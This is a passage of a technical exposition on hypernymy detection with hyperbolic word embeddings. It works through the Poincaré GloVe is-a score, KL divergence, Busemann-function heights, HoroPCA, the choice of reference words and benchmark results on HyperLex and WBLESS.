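A positive score means that $w$ is the broader word. The smallest region that holds 95% of a diagonal Gaussian is an ellipsoid with volume $C\,\sigma_1\sigma_2\cdots\sigma_n$, where $C$ depends only on the number of dimensions. The score above is the logarithm of the ratio of $w$'s volume to the other word's, in which $C$ cancels. Multiplying every standard deviation in the vocabulary by the same number doesn't change any score.

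With the heights from the earlier two-disc example, *animal* has a standard deviation of 3 in each disc and *dog* has a standard deviation of 1. The ellipse for *animal* therefore has nine times the area, and "dog is an animal" scores $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$. In fifty dimensions, small differences in width produce large differences in volume. A score of 5 means that $w$ has about 148 times the volume of $v$, but its standard deviations need only be about 10.5% larger.

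The paper's Algorithm 1, which sets out these steps, contains two errors. First, it subtracts the second word's log standard deviations from the first's, so "dog is an animal" would get a negative score. The paper reports positive HyperLex correlations, so the experiments presumably used the sign given in the text. Second, the algorithm divides the horizontal coordinate by $\sqrt2$ to get the mean. Since $x=\mu/\sqrt2$, it should multiply by $\sqrt2$. The resulting means are half as large as they should be, but the score doesn't use them.

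Leaving out the means causes a more serious problem. Each word's log standard deviations add up to a single number, and the score is the difference between two such numbers. The score therefore ranks the whole vocabulary from specific to general, and one of any two words will nearly always count as broader, even if the words are unrelated. If *furniture* is as broad as *animal*, "dog is a furniture" scores exactly as high as "dog is an animal".

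One remedy is to find related words by distance and use the score only to rank them. For their own examples, Țifrea and colleagues picked words from the hundred nearest neighbours of a given word and sorted them by score. For *reptile*, the list starts with *amphibians* and *carnivore* and ends with *alligator* and *triceratops*. Vilnis and McCallum had already found that size alone is a weak guide to is-a relations. On Baroni and colleagues' 2012 test set, the difference in size between two Gaussians did worse than the cosine similarity of their means.

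### Why not the Kullback–Leibler divergence?

The score that Vilnis and McCallum preferred does use the means. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $v$ to $w$ is the average of $\ln(p_v/p_w)$ over points drawn from $v$'s distribution. For one-dimensional Gaussians it equals

$$\mathrm{KL}(v\,\Vert\,w)=\ln\frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_v}+\frac{\sigma_v^2+(\mu_v-\mu_w)^2}{2\sigma_w^2}-\frac12$$

It is low when most of $v$'s distribution lies inside $w$'s, as it should if $v$ is a kind of $w$, and the is-a score is the KL divergence with a minus sign. On the same test set, this score reached an average precision of 0.80 with diagonal Gaussians, against 0.73 for cosine similarity. (A score that ranked every true pair above every false one would get 1.)

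For Gaussians that are close together, the KL divergence is approximately $d_F^2/2$, where $d_F$ is the Fisher distance. Țifrea and colleagues use this to connect Vilnis and McCallum's method with hyperbolic embeddings, but the approximation is poor for Gaussians that are far apart. If two Gaussians have the same mean and one is 1.1 times as wide as the other, $d_F^2/2$ is 0.0091, and the KL divergence is 0.0085 in one direction and 0.0097 in the other. If one is ten times as wide, $d_F^2/2$ is 5.30, and the KL divergences are 1.81 and 47.2. The connection is also weaker than it seems, because Vilnis and McCallum trained the Gaussians for this test on overlap and used the KL divergence only to score the pairs.

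Țifrea and colleagues nevertheless rejected the KL divergence as a score. If the means are equal and $z=\sigma_v/\sigma_w$, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{KL}(v\,\Vert\,w)=\frac{z^2-1}{2}-\ln z$$

This is zero at $z=1$ and rises on both sides. The best hypernym would therefore be a word exactly as wide as the hyponym, and making it wider would worsen the score. When $w$ is twice as wide as $v$, the divergence is 0.32, and when it is ten times as wide, 1.81. Their paper prints the formula as $z^2-1-\log z$, which can't be right, because it gives −0.15 at $z=1/\sqrt2$ and a KL divergence is never negative. But the printed formula also falls and then rises, so the objection also applies to it.

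A made-up example in one dimension shows how the two scores go wrong. *Dog* has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| "Dog is a ..." | Mean | Standard deviation | Log-width score (higher is better) | KL divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *spaniel* | 0 | 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.01 |
| *animal* | 0 | 3 | 1.10 | 0.65 |
| *furniture* | 10 | 3 | 1.10 | 6.21 |

The KL divergence correctly ranks *furniture* well below *animal*, but wrongly ranks *spaniel* first. The log-width score correctly ranks *spaniel* last, but doesn't distinguish *animal* from *furniture*.

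The KL divergence does show the direction of the relation if one calculates it both ways. In one dimension, $\mathrm{KL}(w\,\Vert\,v)$ is larger than $\mathrm{KL}(v\,\Vert\,w)$ whenever $w$ is the wider Gaussian, wherever the means are. The divergence from *animal* to *dog* is 2.90, and from *dog* to *animal* it is 0.65. The objection of Țifrea and colleagues therefore rules out a single KL divergence as a measure of generality, but it doesn't show that the KL divergence is a bad test of is-a relations. The means are useful for testing is-a relations, and Țifrea and colleagues' score leaves them out.

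## Centring and rotating the embedding, step by step

The is-a score depends on the frame in each disc. Țifrea and colleagues choose each frame so that a set of presumably general words lies high in the half-plane and a set of presumably specific words lies low. They take these reference words from frequency lists or from WordNet.

### The steps in one disc

1. Average the positions of the general words to get a point $g$, and the positions of the specific words to get a point $s$. These are ordinary averages of the coordinates on the page.
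2. Take the midpoint $m=(g+s)/2$.
3. Replace every word's position $y$ by $(-m)\oplus y$, the Möbius translation that brings $m$ to the centre.
4. Rotate the disc about its centre until $g$ is straight above it.
5. Convert every position $(a,b)$ to the half-plane with

$$x=\frac{2a}{a^2+(1-b)^2},\qquad y=\frac{1-a^2-b^2}{a^2+(1-b)^2}$$

The word's height in this disc is $\ln y$. Steps 3 to 5 apply to the whole vocabulary, not just the reference words, and each of the fifty discs has its own $g$, $s$ and $m$. Țifrea and colleagues assume "for simplicity" that a translation and a rotation are enough. Leaving out reflections doesn't matter, because mirroring the half-plane from left to right doesn't change any heights.

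As an example, let $g=(0,\,0.2)$ and $s=(0.4,\,0)$, so that $m=(0.2,\,0.1)$. The inner product of $-m$ and $g$ is −0.02, and their squared lengths are 0.05 and 0.04, so the translation takes $g$ to

$$(-m)\oplus g=\frac{1.00\,(-0.2,\,-0.1)+0.95\,(0,\,0.2)}{0.962}=(-0.208,\;0.094)$$

This point is to the upper left of the centre, and a clockwise turn of 66° puts it straight above.

| | $g$ | $s$ | $m$ |
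|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | (0, 0.2) | (0.4, 0) | (0.2, 0.1) |
| After translation | (−0.208, 0.094) | (0.212, −0.118) | (0, 0) |
| After rotation | (0, 0.228) | (−0.020, −0.242) | (0, 0) |
| In the half-plane | (0, 1.591) | (−0.026, 0.610) | (0, 1) |
| Height | 0.46 | −0.49 | 0 |

The rotation leaves $s$ slightly to the left of the vertical line. On the page, $m$ is exactly halfway between $g$ and $s$, but the shortest hyperbolic path between them is an arc that narrowly misses $m$. Seen from $m$, the two points are therefore 175° apart instead of 180°.

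### What the steps choose

Fixing a disc completely takes three numbers, but the is-a score uses only differences in height, which depend on a single number. This is easier to see if we define height without using the half-plane.

Let a point travel from the centre of the disc straight towards an ideal point $p$. Once it has covered a long distance $t$, its distance from a word $x$ is close to $t$ plus a constant, and the constant is smaller for words that lie further in the direction of $p$. This constant is the Busemann function of $p$:

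$$B_p(x)=\lim_{t\to\infty}\big(d(x,\gamma(t))-t\big)$$

where $\gamma(t)$ is the travelling point. In flat space the same limit is $-\langle u,x\rangle$, with $u$ the unit vector in the direction of travel, as Jiang, Chang and Mostajeran (2026), in *Horospherical Depth and Busemann Median on Hadamard Manifolds*, point out. The Busemann function is thus the hyperbolic version of an ordinary coordinate with its sign reversed. Keller-Ressel (2020), in *A Theory of Hyperbolic Prototype Learning*, describes it as a "distance to infinity", although unlike a distance it can be negative.

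In the disc, the limit has a simple formula. Put the travelling point at $rp$, with $r$ just below 1. For large $z$, $\operatorname{arcosh} z$ is close to $\ln 2z$, so the distance from $x$ to the travelling point is close to

$$\ln\frac{4\,\lVert rp-x\rVert^2}{(1-\lVert x\rVert^2)(1-r^2)}$$

The distance travelled is $\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, which is close to $\ln\frac{4}{1-r^2}$. Subtracting it and letting $r$ reach 1 gives

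$$B_p(x)=\ln\frac{\lVert p-x\rVert^2}{1-\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

If $p$ is the top of the disc, $(0,1)$, then $\lVert p-x\rVert^2=a^2+(1-b)^2$, and $-B_p(x)$ equals the $\ln y$ of step 5. Height is therefore minus the Busemann function of whichever ideal point is at the top at the time of conversion.

Steps 3 and 4 bring a different ideal point to the top. An isometry preserves distances, so in the limit it can change only the travelling point's starting position. Jiang and colleagues prove that a different starting point adds the same constant to the Busemann function of every word. So after the whole procedure, a word's height is $-B_p(x)$ plus a constant, where $p$ is the ideal point that the steps move to the top, at the end of the ray from $m$ through $g$.

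To find $p$ in the example, we take the direction of $g$ after the translation, $u=(-0.912,\,0.410)$, and undo the translation by calculating $m\oplus u$, which gives $p=(-0.68,\,0.73)$. The formula for $B_p$ then gives heights in the original disc, without moving any word. The last row of the table shows the result without centring. The point $g$ is already straight above the centre, so the disc stays as it is and the ideal point is $(0,1)$.

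| | Height of $g$ | Height of $s$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal point (−0.68, 0.73), original disc | 0.25 | −0.71 | 0.96 |
| Same ideal point, after all five steps | 0.46 | −0.49 | 0.96 |
| Ideal point (0, 1), no centring | 0.41 | −0.32 | 0.73 |

The first two rows differ by 0.21 in both columns, and this constant cancels in the is-a score. Centring therefore affects the score only by changing the ideal point, which it improves here. The heights of two words cannot differ by more than the distance between the words, which is 0.96 for $g$ and $s$. Their height difference is nearly all of this distance with centring and about three-quarters of it without.

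For the is-a score, each disc thus needs only the angle of its ideal point, so fifty discs need fifty numbers instead of 150.

Words with the same height lie on a circle that sits inside the disc and touches its edge at $p$. Mathematicians call this circle a horosphere, because in higher dimensions it is a sphere. In the half-plane, with $p$ at the top, these circles become horizontal lines. According to *Klein Neural Networks++* (2026), the distance between two horospheres with the same ideal point equals the difference between their Busemann values. Moving a word a distance of 1 straight towards $p$ therefore raises its height by 1, wherever the word starts.

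### How much depends on the ideal point

Suppose two words are at $(0,\,0.5)$ and $(0,\,-0.5)$. If the ideal point is at the top, their heights are 1.10 and −1.10, so the first word counts as more general by 2.20. If it is at the side, both words have the same height. If it is at the bottom, the second word counts as more general by 2.20.

Smaller errors in the angle also matter, especially for words near the edge. The table gives the difference in height between an upper and a lower word as the ideal point moves away from the top.

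| Angle of ideal point from the top | Words at (0, ±0.5) | Words at (0, ±0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.20 | 5.89 |
| 30° | 1.71 | 2.60 |
| 60° | 0.85 | 1.09 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 180° | −2.20 | −5.89 |

An error of 30° would reduce the difference by 13% in flat space, but here the reduction is 22% for the inner pair and 56% for the outer pair. This suggests that height is more sensitive to the choice of reference words in embeddings trained with $h(x)=x^2$, which spread out further, than in those trained with $\cosh^2 x$.

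Choosing the opposite ideal point reverses the order of these two words, but not of every pair. A word at the centre has height 0 for any ideal point. A word at $(0.5,\,0)$ has height −0.51 whether the ideal point is at the top or the bottom, so it ranks below the central word both times. In flat space, however, reversing an axis always reverses the order. Jiang and colleagues prove that if every ideal point had an opposite that exactly reversed its heights, the space would have no curvature. So if a disc has its ideal point on the wrong side, one has to recalculate the heights from the other side rather than just change their signs.

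The procedure also doesn't measure how reliable a direction is. If the general and specific words are thoroughly mixed in one disc, with $g$ and $s$ only 0.001 apart, step 4 still rotates $g$ to the top, even though the direction from $m$ to $g$ may depend on a handful of words. The heights from this disc then count as much in the total as those from a disc that separates the two sets clearly. Geometrically, adding the heights with equal weights amounts to choosing one ideal point for all fifty discs, at the end of a path that moves equally fast in each. A path that moved faster in the discs with the clearest separation would give those discs more weight, and would be just as legitimate.

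### Height and radius

Measuring radius requires an origin inside the disc, which takes two numbers to choose, while measuring height requires only the angle of an ideal point $p$. As the origin, which represents the root of the hierarchy, moves infinitely far away towards $p$, the difference in radius between two words approaches their difference in height, with the sign reversed.

Radius works if the general words are in the middle with the specific ones all around them, and height works if the general words are on one side. Suppose a root is at the centre of the disc and three leaves are at distance 0.9 from it on the page, 120° apart. Radius gives 0 for the root and 2.94 for every leaf, which correctly ranks the root as most general. If the ideal point is directly behind one leaf, height wrongly ranks that leaf first, at 2.94, with the root at 0 and the other leaves at −2.66. An ideal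 point midway between two leaves puts the root first, at 0, with the leaves at −1.57, −1.57 and −2.94. But a leaf this far out ranks above the root whenever it is within about 26° of the ideal point, so with seven or more evenly spaced leaves, no ideal point puts the root first.

Using many discs changes this, because height contains a part that depends only on radius. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *BusemannFormer*, separate the two parts. For a word at radius $r$, in a direction that makes an angle $\theta$ with the ideal point,

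$$-B_p(x)=-\ln\cosh r\;-\;\ln(1-\tanh r\,\cos\theta)$$

The first term is never positive and falls as the word moves outwards, whatever the ideal point. The second is positive for words on the same side as the ideal point and negative for words on the opposite side. When heights from fifty discs are added, the first terms accumulate, whereas the second terms partly cancel unless the ideal points are well chosen.

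Averaged over all ideal points of a disc, a word's height is $\ln(1-\lVert x\rVert^2)$, which is 0 at the centre, −0.29 at radius 0.5 and −1.66 at radius 0.9. Ranking words by their total height over fifty randomly chosen ideal points would therefore still tend to place words near the centres of their discs as general. If words near the centre are more general, this total will correlate with generality even when the directions carry no information. A fair test of the rotation step should compare it with random rotations of the same centred discs.

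Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation Has a Geometry*, compared the two readings directly, though for uncertainty rather than generality. They trained a small network to map the internal states of language models into a Poincaré ball so that states where the model is unsure of the next token score higher than states where it is confident. The score was either the radius or the Busemann function of an ideal point learned along with the map. On new problems, the Busemann function ordered 85 to 90% of pairs correctly, and the radius 82 to 89%. So either score can represent an ordering about equally well if training arranges the points to suit it. GloVe training doesn't arrange points to suit either score, so the result doesn't settle which reading is better for word embeddings.

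### Averages that do not move with the words

The procedure is meant to find the same ideal point wherever training leaves the embedding. Strictly speaking, it doesn't, because steps 1 and 2 average coordinates on the page. These averages rotate with the words, but they don't move with them under a Möbius translation.

Two points on one diameter are enough to show it. The average of 0 and 0.8 is 0.4. The translation that brings 0.8 to the centre takes these two points to −0.8 and 0, whose average is −0.4, but it takes the old average to

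$$\frac{0.4-0.8}{1-0.4\times0.8}=-0.59$$

The discrepancy can even reverse the order of all words along the diameter. Suppose the two points are the general words, and add one specific word at 0.45. In the original disc, $g=0.4$ is to the left of $s=0.45$, so the procedure gives the ideal point at the left end of the diameter. After the translation, the specific word is at −0.55 and $g$ is at −0.4, so the procedure gives the right end, although the distances and the reference words are the same. Such a reversal happens only when $g$ and $s$ are close together. In the earlier example, with $g=(0,\,0.2)$ and $s=(0.4,\,0)$ each treated as a single word, first translating the disc so that $s$ is at the centre shifts the ideal point by less than 2°.

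The Fréchet mean solves the problem. It is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to the words:

$$\mu=\underset{y}{\operatorname{argmin}}\sum_{x} d(x,y)^2$$

The Fréchet mean is defined using only distances, so it moves with the words under any isometry. In flat space it is the ordinary average. In hyperbolic space it always exists and is unique, as Chami and colleagues note, but a program generally has to find it by gradient descent. For two points, it is the midpoint of the shortest path between them. The Fréchet mean of 0 and 0.8 is 0.5, and the translation moves it to −0.5, which is the Fréchet mean of −0.8 and 0. In the three-word example, the Fréchet mean of the general words is now to the right of the specific word in both placements.

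Another kind of centre has a closed formula. The Lorentz model represents the points of hyperbolic space as vectors on a curved sheet in one extra dimension. Adding these vectors and rescaling the sum so that it lies on the sheet gives the Lorentz centroid. Yao and colleagues use this centroid in a neural network for graphs, and remark that it is generally not the Fréchet mean. But if an isometry moves the words, the centroid moves with them, because isometries act on the vectors as linear maps.

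Both alternatives are more sensitive to words that lie far out. For example, 99 reference words might lie at the centre of the disc while one has drifted to within 0.00001 of the edge, the limit set by Nickel and Kiela's software. That word is at a hyperbolic distance of 12.2 from the centre.

| Kind of average | Moves with the words under a translation | Radius of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates on the page | no | 0.02 |
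| Fréchet mean | yes | 0.12 |
| Lorentz centroid | yes | 3.8 |
| Busemann median | yes | 0 |

The page average resists outliers because the disc squeezes distant points together near its edge. Lorentz vectors grow exponentially with radius, so one outlying word can outweigh all the others. Jiang and colleagues prove that if a fixed share of the points moves towards an ideal point, the Fréchet mean moves to the edge with them.

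They propose the Busemann median as a remedy. For each ideal point, one finds the share of words that are no higher than a candidate point. The smallest share is the candidate's depth, and the median is the point with the greatest depth. It depends on how words rank in each direction, not on how far out they are. In a disc, some point always has a depth of at least one-third, and stray words cannot drag the median arbitrarily far if they make up less than a quarter of the total. For a finite list of words, the median may be a small region instead of a single point, and one then needs a rule for choosing a point within it.

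The page averages probably do little harm to the results of Țifrea and colleagues, since training with ordinary starting values tends to leave the words around the centre. They would be riskier for an embedding that started near the edge, like some of those that Cho and colleagues trained. Moving the Fréchet mean of the whole vocabulary to the centre before step 1 would be a simple precaution. Two copies of an embedding would then differ only by a rotation or reflection about the centre, and the page averages would rotate or reflect with the embedding.

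### Choosing ideal points by variance

Chami and colleagues' HoroPCA finds ideal points without any reference words. It adapts principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in flat space along which the data vary most. PCA does this by choosing the line on which the projected points have the largest variance.

The obvious way to project in hyperbolic space is to send each word to the nearest point on a line, but this distorts distances badly. Chami and colleagues show that it shortens any path at a distance of at least $r$ from the line by a factor of at least $\cosh r$, which is about 10 for $r=3$. HoroPCA instead slides each word along its horosphere until it meets a line that ends at $p$. This keeps the word's Busemann value, so the distance between two projected words is exactly their difference in height. The first ideal point is the one that maximises the average squared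 distance between projected words:

$$p_1=\underset{p}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{x,y}\big(B_p(x)-B_p(y)\big)^2$$

For a single disc, HoroPCA tries every angle and keeps the one that spreads the heights out most. Each further component adds another ideal point, chosen to raise the variance as much as possible. The calculation never uses an average position, and moving the line sideways doesn't change the distances between projections. HoroPCA therefore finds the same ideal point in every translated or rotated copy of an embedding, unlike the procedure of Țifrea and colleagues.

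HoroPCA works well for simplifying hyperbolic data. When Chami and colleagues reduced ten-dimensional embeddings of four hierarchies to two dimensions, the average relative error in pairwise distances was between 0.13 and 0.19 for HoroPCA, compared with 0.18 to 0.37 for a hyperbolic autoencoder. They also used the Busemann values as ordinary features for classifying the nodes of three small networks. After rescaling, these features raised a standard classifier's accuracy on the three networks from 69.9% to 72.2%, from 20.7% to 25.0% and from 92.3% to 92.8%.

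But the direction of greatest variance need not be the direction of generality. In the disc with a root at the centre and three leaves around it, the variance of the four heights is 5.35 when the ideal point is directly behind a leaf, and 1.09 when it is midway between two leaves. HoroPCA would pick the first, which ranks a leaf above the root, over the second, which ranks the root highest. More generally, an ideal point behind a large branch separates that branch from everything else, which often produces more variance than separating broad words from narrow ones. Chami and colleagues' plot of WordNet's mammals does show *feline* above *cat* and *cat* above *Burmese cat*. However, that embedding came from Nickel and Kiela's method, which trains on the hierarchy itself, and a two-dimensional plot can show a hierarchy even if no single ideal point orders it.

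One could combine the strengths of both methods by keeping the reference words but not averaging their positions. In each disc, one would choose the angle whose ideal point gives the largest gap, defined as the mean height of the general words minus the mean height of the specific words. The gap depends only on differences in height, so it is the same in every copy of the embedding. With one word in each set, the best ideal point is the end of the path from the specific word through the general one. The size of the gap would also show how well each disc separates the two sets, and so how much weight to give it in the total. Like the original procedure, this one would depend on the quality of the reference words.

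## Choosing the reference words: frequency lists or WordNet

The steps above turn any two sets of reference words into a frame, so the quality of the frame depends on the words chosen. Țifrea and colleagues tried two ways of choosing them, one based on word frequency and one on WordNet.

### Filling the two sets

The frequency method starts with the 50,000 most frequent of the 190,000 words. It uses the top 5,000 of these as the general words and the bottom 5,000 as the specific words. It excludes words below rank 50,000 because very rare words may have had too little training for their positions in the embedding to be meaningful.

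The frequency method assumes that common words are broader than rare ones. This holds for *animal* and *spaniel*, but *mammal* is broader than *dog* and less common. The lists also aren't limited to nouns, so the general set presumably includes words like *the* and *was*, and the specific set many surnames and place names. The resulting axis may therefore measure frequency instead of generality.

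The WordNet method takes $x$ general words from the top four levels, starting at the root, and $x$ specific words from the bottom three levels, breaking ties at random. Țifrea and colleagues report results for $x = 20$ and $x = 400$, and call this method weakly supervised.

Because WordNet is most detailed in biology, its bottom levels probably consist largely of animals and plants. An axis that runs from *entity* to a list of organisms could therefore partly reflect subject matter as well as generality. This could be checked on WBLESS, where half of the 200 target nouns are animate and half inanimate. If the axis measures generality, it should work about equally well for both halves, but Țifrea and colleagues report only the overall accuracy.

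Neither method uses any is-a pairs. The lists may include *entity* as a general word and a breed of dog as a specific one, but they don't link the two. The reference words only determine one ideal point per disc, so choosing them doesn't change the trained embedding. Trying a different list means recomputing a few averages rather than retraining, which would take another fifty passes through 700 million co-occurrence counts.

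### Results on HyperLex and WBLESS

All the models in the table have fifty discs and were trained on the same Wikipedia text. The first two rows are the published results, and the others come from an earlier version of the paper. Țifrea and colleagues first trained the models in the first two rows on the 50,000 most frequent words, then used the resulting positions as starting points for training on the full vocabulary.

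| Training | $h$ | HyperLex, frequency lists | HyperLex, 20+20 | HyperLex, 400+400 | WBLESS, frequency lists | WBLESS, 20+20 | WBLESS, 400+400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190,000 words, head start | $\cosh^2 x$ | 0.284 | 0.360 | 0.402 | 0.575 | 0.728 | 0.749 |
| 190,000 words, head start | $x^2$ | 0.341 | 0.344 | 0.421 | 0.652 | 0.781 | 0.790 |
| 190,000 words | $\cosh^2 x$ | 0.277 | 0.359 | 0.411 | 0.574 | 0.749 | 0.761 |
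| 190,000 words | $x^2$ | 0.310 | 0.365 | 0.413 | 0.647 | 0.771 | 0.760 |
| 50,000 words | $\cosh^2 x$ | 0.295 | 0.368 | 0.412 | 0.630 | 0.739 | 0.813 |
| 50,000 words | $x^2$ | 0.309 | 0.365 | 0.430 | 0.649 | 0.752 | 0.810 |

A score based on word frequency alone gets 0.279 on HyperLex. When the reference words come from frequency lists, the published $\cosh^2 x$ model gets 0.284, so its discs and ideal points add almost nothing to word frequency. The $x^2$ model does better, at 0.341.

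Among earlier methods that use no labels, Gaussian embeddings scored 0.206. The two best results came from Chang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Inclusion Vector Embedding for Unsupervised Hypernymy Detection*. They measured a word's generality by adding up its coordinates, which are never negative. Their vectors of 100 coordinates scored 0.333, and their uncompressed vectors, with one coordinate for every context word, scored 0.345. Both used only 51.2 million words of text, about a twenty-seventh of what Țifrea and colleagues used. When Chang, Wang and colleagues used their whole Wikipedia corpus, the uncompressed vectors' score fell to 0.310.

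However, Chang and colleagues multiplied the difference in generality by the similarity of the two words, whereas the is-a score of Țifrea and colleagues doesn't include similarity. Without that factor, the two earlier results drop to 0.312 and 0.318, so height in the $x^2$ model is slightly better than either as a pure generality coordinate.

The published version of *Poincaré GloVe* (2019) presents 0.652 as a new record for unsupervised WBLESS accuracy. That beats the baselines in its table, 0.48 and 0.58, but not the 0.69 that Roller and colleagues had already reported from raw counts of Hearst patterns, which need no labelled pairs and have no settings to tune.

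With 800 reference words, the published $x^2$ model scores 0.421 on HyperLex and 0.790 on WBLESS. Nickel and Kiela's hyperbolic embedding, trained on WordNet's is-a pairs, scores 0.512 and 0.86, so the $x^2$ model comes quite close given how little information it takes from WordNet. It also beats their flat embedding on HyperLex and beats a classifier that Weeds and colleagues trained on labelled pairs, which scored 0.75 on WBLESS.

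The WBLESS result is also closer to the limit than it looks. If the four kinds of negative pair are equally common, a perfect generality coordinate would correctly classify the true hypernyms, the reversed pairs and the pairs with a shared hypernym, but it would have to guess on part-whole pairs and random pairs. Its accuracy would be $0.5 + 0.5\times(0.25+0.25+0.125+0.125)$, or 0.875. Doing better requires information about which words are related.

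### Are twenty words enough?

Țifrea and colleagues write that "a very small amount of supervision (e.g. 20 words from WordNet)" significantly improves performance over the frequency lists. Each of the two sets contains 20 words, so the method uses 40 in total.

On WBLESS, the claim is true for every model. Replacing the frequency lists with 20+20 words raises accuracy by 0.10 to 0.18. In the published $x^2$ model, accuracy rises from 0.652 to 0.781, and another 760 words add only 0.009. The usual version of the test has 1,668 pairs, so the standard error of an accuracy near 0.78 is about 0.01, and the 0.009 gain could easily be chance.

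On HyperLex, the same model barely improves, from 0.341 to 0.344, and reaches 0.421 only with the 400+400 words. The published $\cosh^2 x$ model, by contrast, gains 0.076 from the first 40 words.

The four models from the earlier version gain between 0.055 and 0.082 on HyperLex, but the published $x^2$ model gains only 0.003. Its gain is smaller because the head start raised the result for frequency lists from 0.310 to 0.341, while the result for 20+20 words fell from 0.365 to 0.344. The fall may come from an unlucky draw, since twenty words are a small sample and ties are broken at random. Țifrea and colleagues give a single figure for each setting, with no spread over repeated draws. Drawing the 40 words a hundred times would show how much the result depends on luck, and it would take little compute because it involves no training.

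The 40 words probably help more on WBLESS than on HyperLex partly because WBLESS consists of concrete nouns, which an axis built from nouns should suit better than one built from all kinds of frequent words. HyperLex also includes 453 verb pairs, though Țifrea and colleagues don't state whether they used all of it or only the nouns. Its ratings also depend on relatedness, which no choice of axis can supply. The 40 words may also mostly correct a few discs that the frequency lists had pointed the wrong way. Comparing the ideal points from the two methods disc by disc would settle this.

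### Overlap with the test words

If reference words also appear in the test pairs, the results could look better than they should. Țifrea and colleagues don't report whether any words overlapped or whether they removed any that did.

The overlap on WBLESS is probably small. Its typical hypernyms are words like *animal*, which is six steps below *entity* in WordNet 3.0, through physical entity, object, whole, living thing and organism. The top four levels stop at *whole*, so the general set contains words like *object*, not *animal* or *mammal*. This makes the gain on WBLESS more impressive, because an axis chosen from far more abstract words still tends to put *animal* above *cat*.

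HyperLex is more likely to share words with the reference sets. Vulić and colleagues took its 1,843 different nouns mainly from a database of free associations, where people had written down the first word that a cue brought to mind. These are mostly familiar words, and a few hundred abstract nouns from the top of WordNet could well include some of them. The specific set is less likely to overlap, since few people would come up with a word from the very bottom of WordNet.

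Even with complete overlap, the method couldn't memorise the answers, because it fixes only fifty angles and each word in the larger sets contributes just 1/400 of an average. In the 20+20 sets, each word contributes 1/20, so one shared word could matter more.

Even with shared words removed, HyperLex would still depend partly on WordNet. Vulić and colleagues used WordNet to label the candidate pairs by relation, including the number of levels between the words, and then sampled from each group. People rated the pairs, but WordNet influenced which pairs they saw. An axis taken from WordNet might therefore do better on HyperLex than on word pairs chosen in some other way.

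Circularity also affected a plot in which Țifrea and colleagues compare the widths of their Gaussians with WordNet levels. In the earlier version, they chose the frame with WordNet, which guaranteed some agreement. In the published version, they used the 1,000 most and 1,000 least frequent words instead. The widths still correlate with WordNet levels, and this agreement is real evidence. The code is public, so anyone could run the equivalent check for the test scores by deleting the test words from the reference sets.

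### Context entropy

Text contains other clues to generality, which could fill the two sets without WordNet. One is how informative a word's contexts are. The context word *barks* narrows down what the sentence is about much more than *eats* does. Santus and colleagues built a measure called SLQS on this idea in 2014. It uses the Shannon entropy of a context word $c$,

$$H(c)=-\sum_{w}p(w\mid c)\,\log_2 p(w\mid c)$$

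where $p(w\mid c)$ is the share of $c$'s co-occurrences that are with word $w$. A context that occurs equally often with two words has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that occurs equally often with 1,024 words has 10 bits. For each word $x$, SLQS takes the $N$ contexts most strongly associated with it and finds their median entropy, $E_x$. The score for "$x$ is a $y$" is

$$\text{SLQS}(x,y)=1-\frac{E_x}{E_y}$$

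Suppose the contexts of *spaniel* have a median entropy of 4 bits and those of *animal* 8 bits. "A spaniel is an animal" then scores 0.5, and the reverse scores −1. Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg (2016), in *Hypernyms under Siege*, also tried the plain difference $E_y-E_x$, which gives 4 and −4. Like the is-a score of Țifrea and colleagues, both versions don't measure whether the two words are related, so Roller and colleagues multiplied SLQS by cosine similarity.

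SLQS is based on the assumption that general words appear in general contexts. That can fail for a general word that people use mainly in a specialised field, as *vertebrate* is in biology. A simpler variant uses the entropy of the word's own distribution over contexts, on the assumption that general words appear in varied contexts. The two measure different things. Shwartz and colleagues found a rank correlation between them of at most 0.448 when contexts came from a window of neighbouring words, and at most 0.097 when they came from grammatical links. In most of the comparisons in *More than just Frequency?* (2021), the word's own entropy did better than that of its contexts. Common words tend to have more varied neighbours, though, so this variant may partly measure frequency.

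In Roller and colleagues' tests, SLQS with cosine similarity had an accuracy of 0.67 on WBLESS, slightly above hyperbolic GloVe with frequency lists, but its correlation on the HyperLex nouns was only 0.16. Measures of context inclusion did better on HyperLex and worse on WBLESS. They assume that a narrow word's contexts are a subset of the broad word's, so that *animal* could replace *cat* in most sentences. One of them, invCL, also checks that the broad word has contexts the narrow one lacks, and it scored 0.43 on HyperLex and 0.60 on WBLESS. Its HyperLex score matches hyperbolic GloVe's best result and needs no reference words, but it took vectors with 732,000 coordinates.

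Shwartz and colleagues compared many such measures on four collections of word pairs and found no overall winner. Entropy measures were good at telling hypernyms from synonyms, antonyms and words with a shared hypernym, while inclusion measures were better at telling them from parts and wholes. They also tested the reverse assumption, that a hypernym's contexts are included in the hyponym's, since people rarely write "the mammal arrested the thieves". A measure based on this assumption separated hypernyms from unrelated words perfectly among the hundred top-ranked pairs. If inclusion and its reverse can both succeed, success on one kind of test is weak support for either assumption.

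### Phrases that state the relation

Hearst patterns are much more direct. Roller and colleagues searched Wikipedia and a large news collection for ten patterns, such as "Y including X" and "X and other Y". To reduce errors, they kept a pair of terms only if at least two patterns had produced it and the reverse pair was not more common. That left 431,000 different pairs, covering 243,000 terms.

The method assumes that writers mention both words in one sentence, in the right construction, and mean an is-a relation by it. Writers often don't mention both words, because many true relations are too obvious or too odd to write down. *Inferring Concept Hierarchies from Text Corpora via Hyperbolic Embeddings* gives the example that a long-tailed macaque is an entity, which is true but not something people write. Even when both words appear in the right construction, the is-a reading can fail if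 the words have several meanings. In the paper's data, an area is a spot, a spot is a commercial, a commercial is a promotion, and a promotion is an area.

Roller and colleagues filled the gaps by compressing the table of pattern counts, much as GloVe compresses co-occurrence counts. First they corrected each count for how often its two words appear in patterns overall. *France* appears with *country* more often than with *republic* partly because *country* is a more common word. Compression raised WBLESS accuracy from 0.69 for the raw counts to 0.87, but lowered the HyperLex correlation from 0.62 to 0.53.

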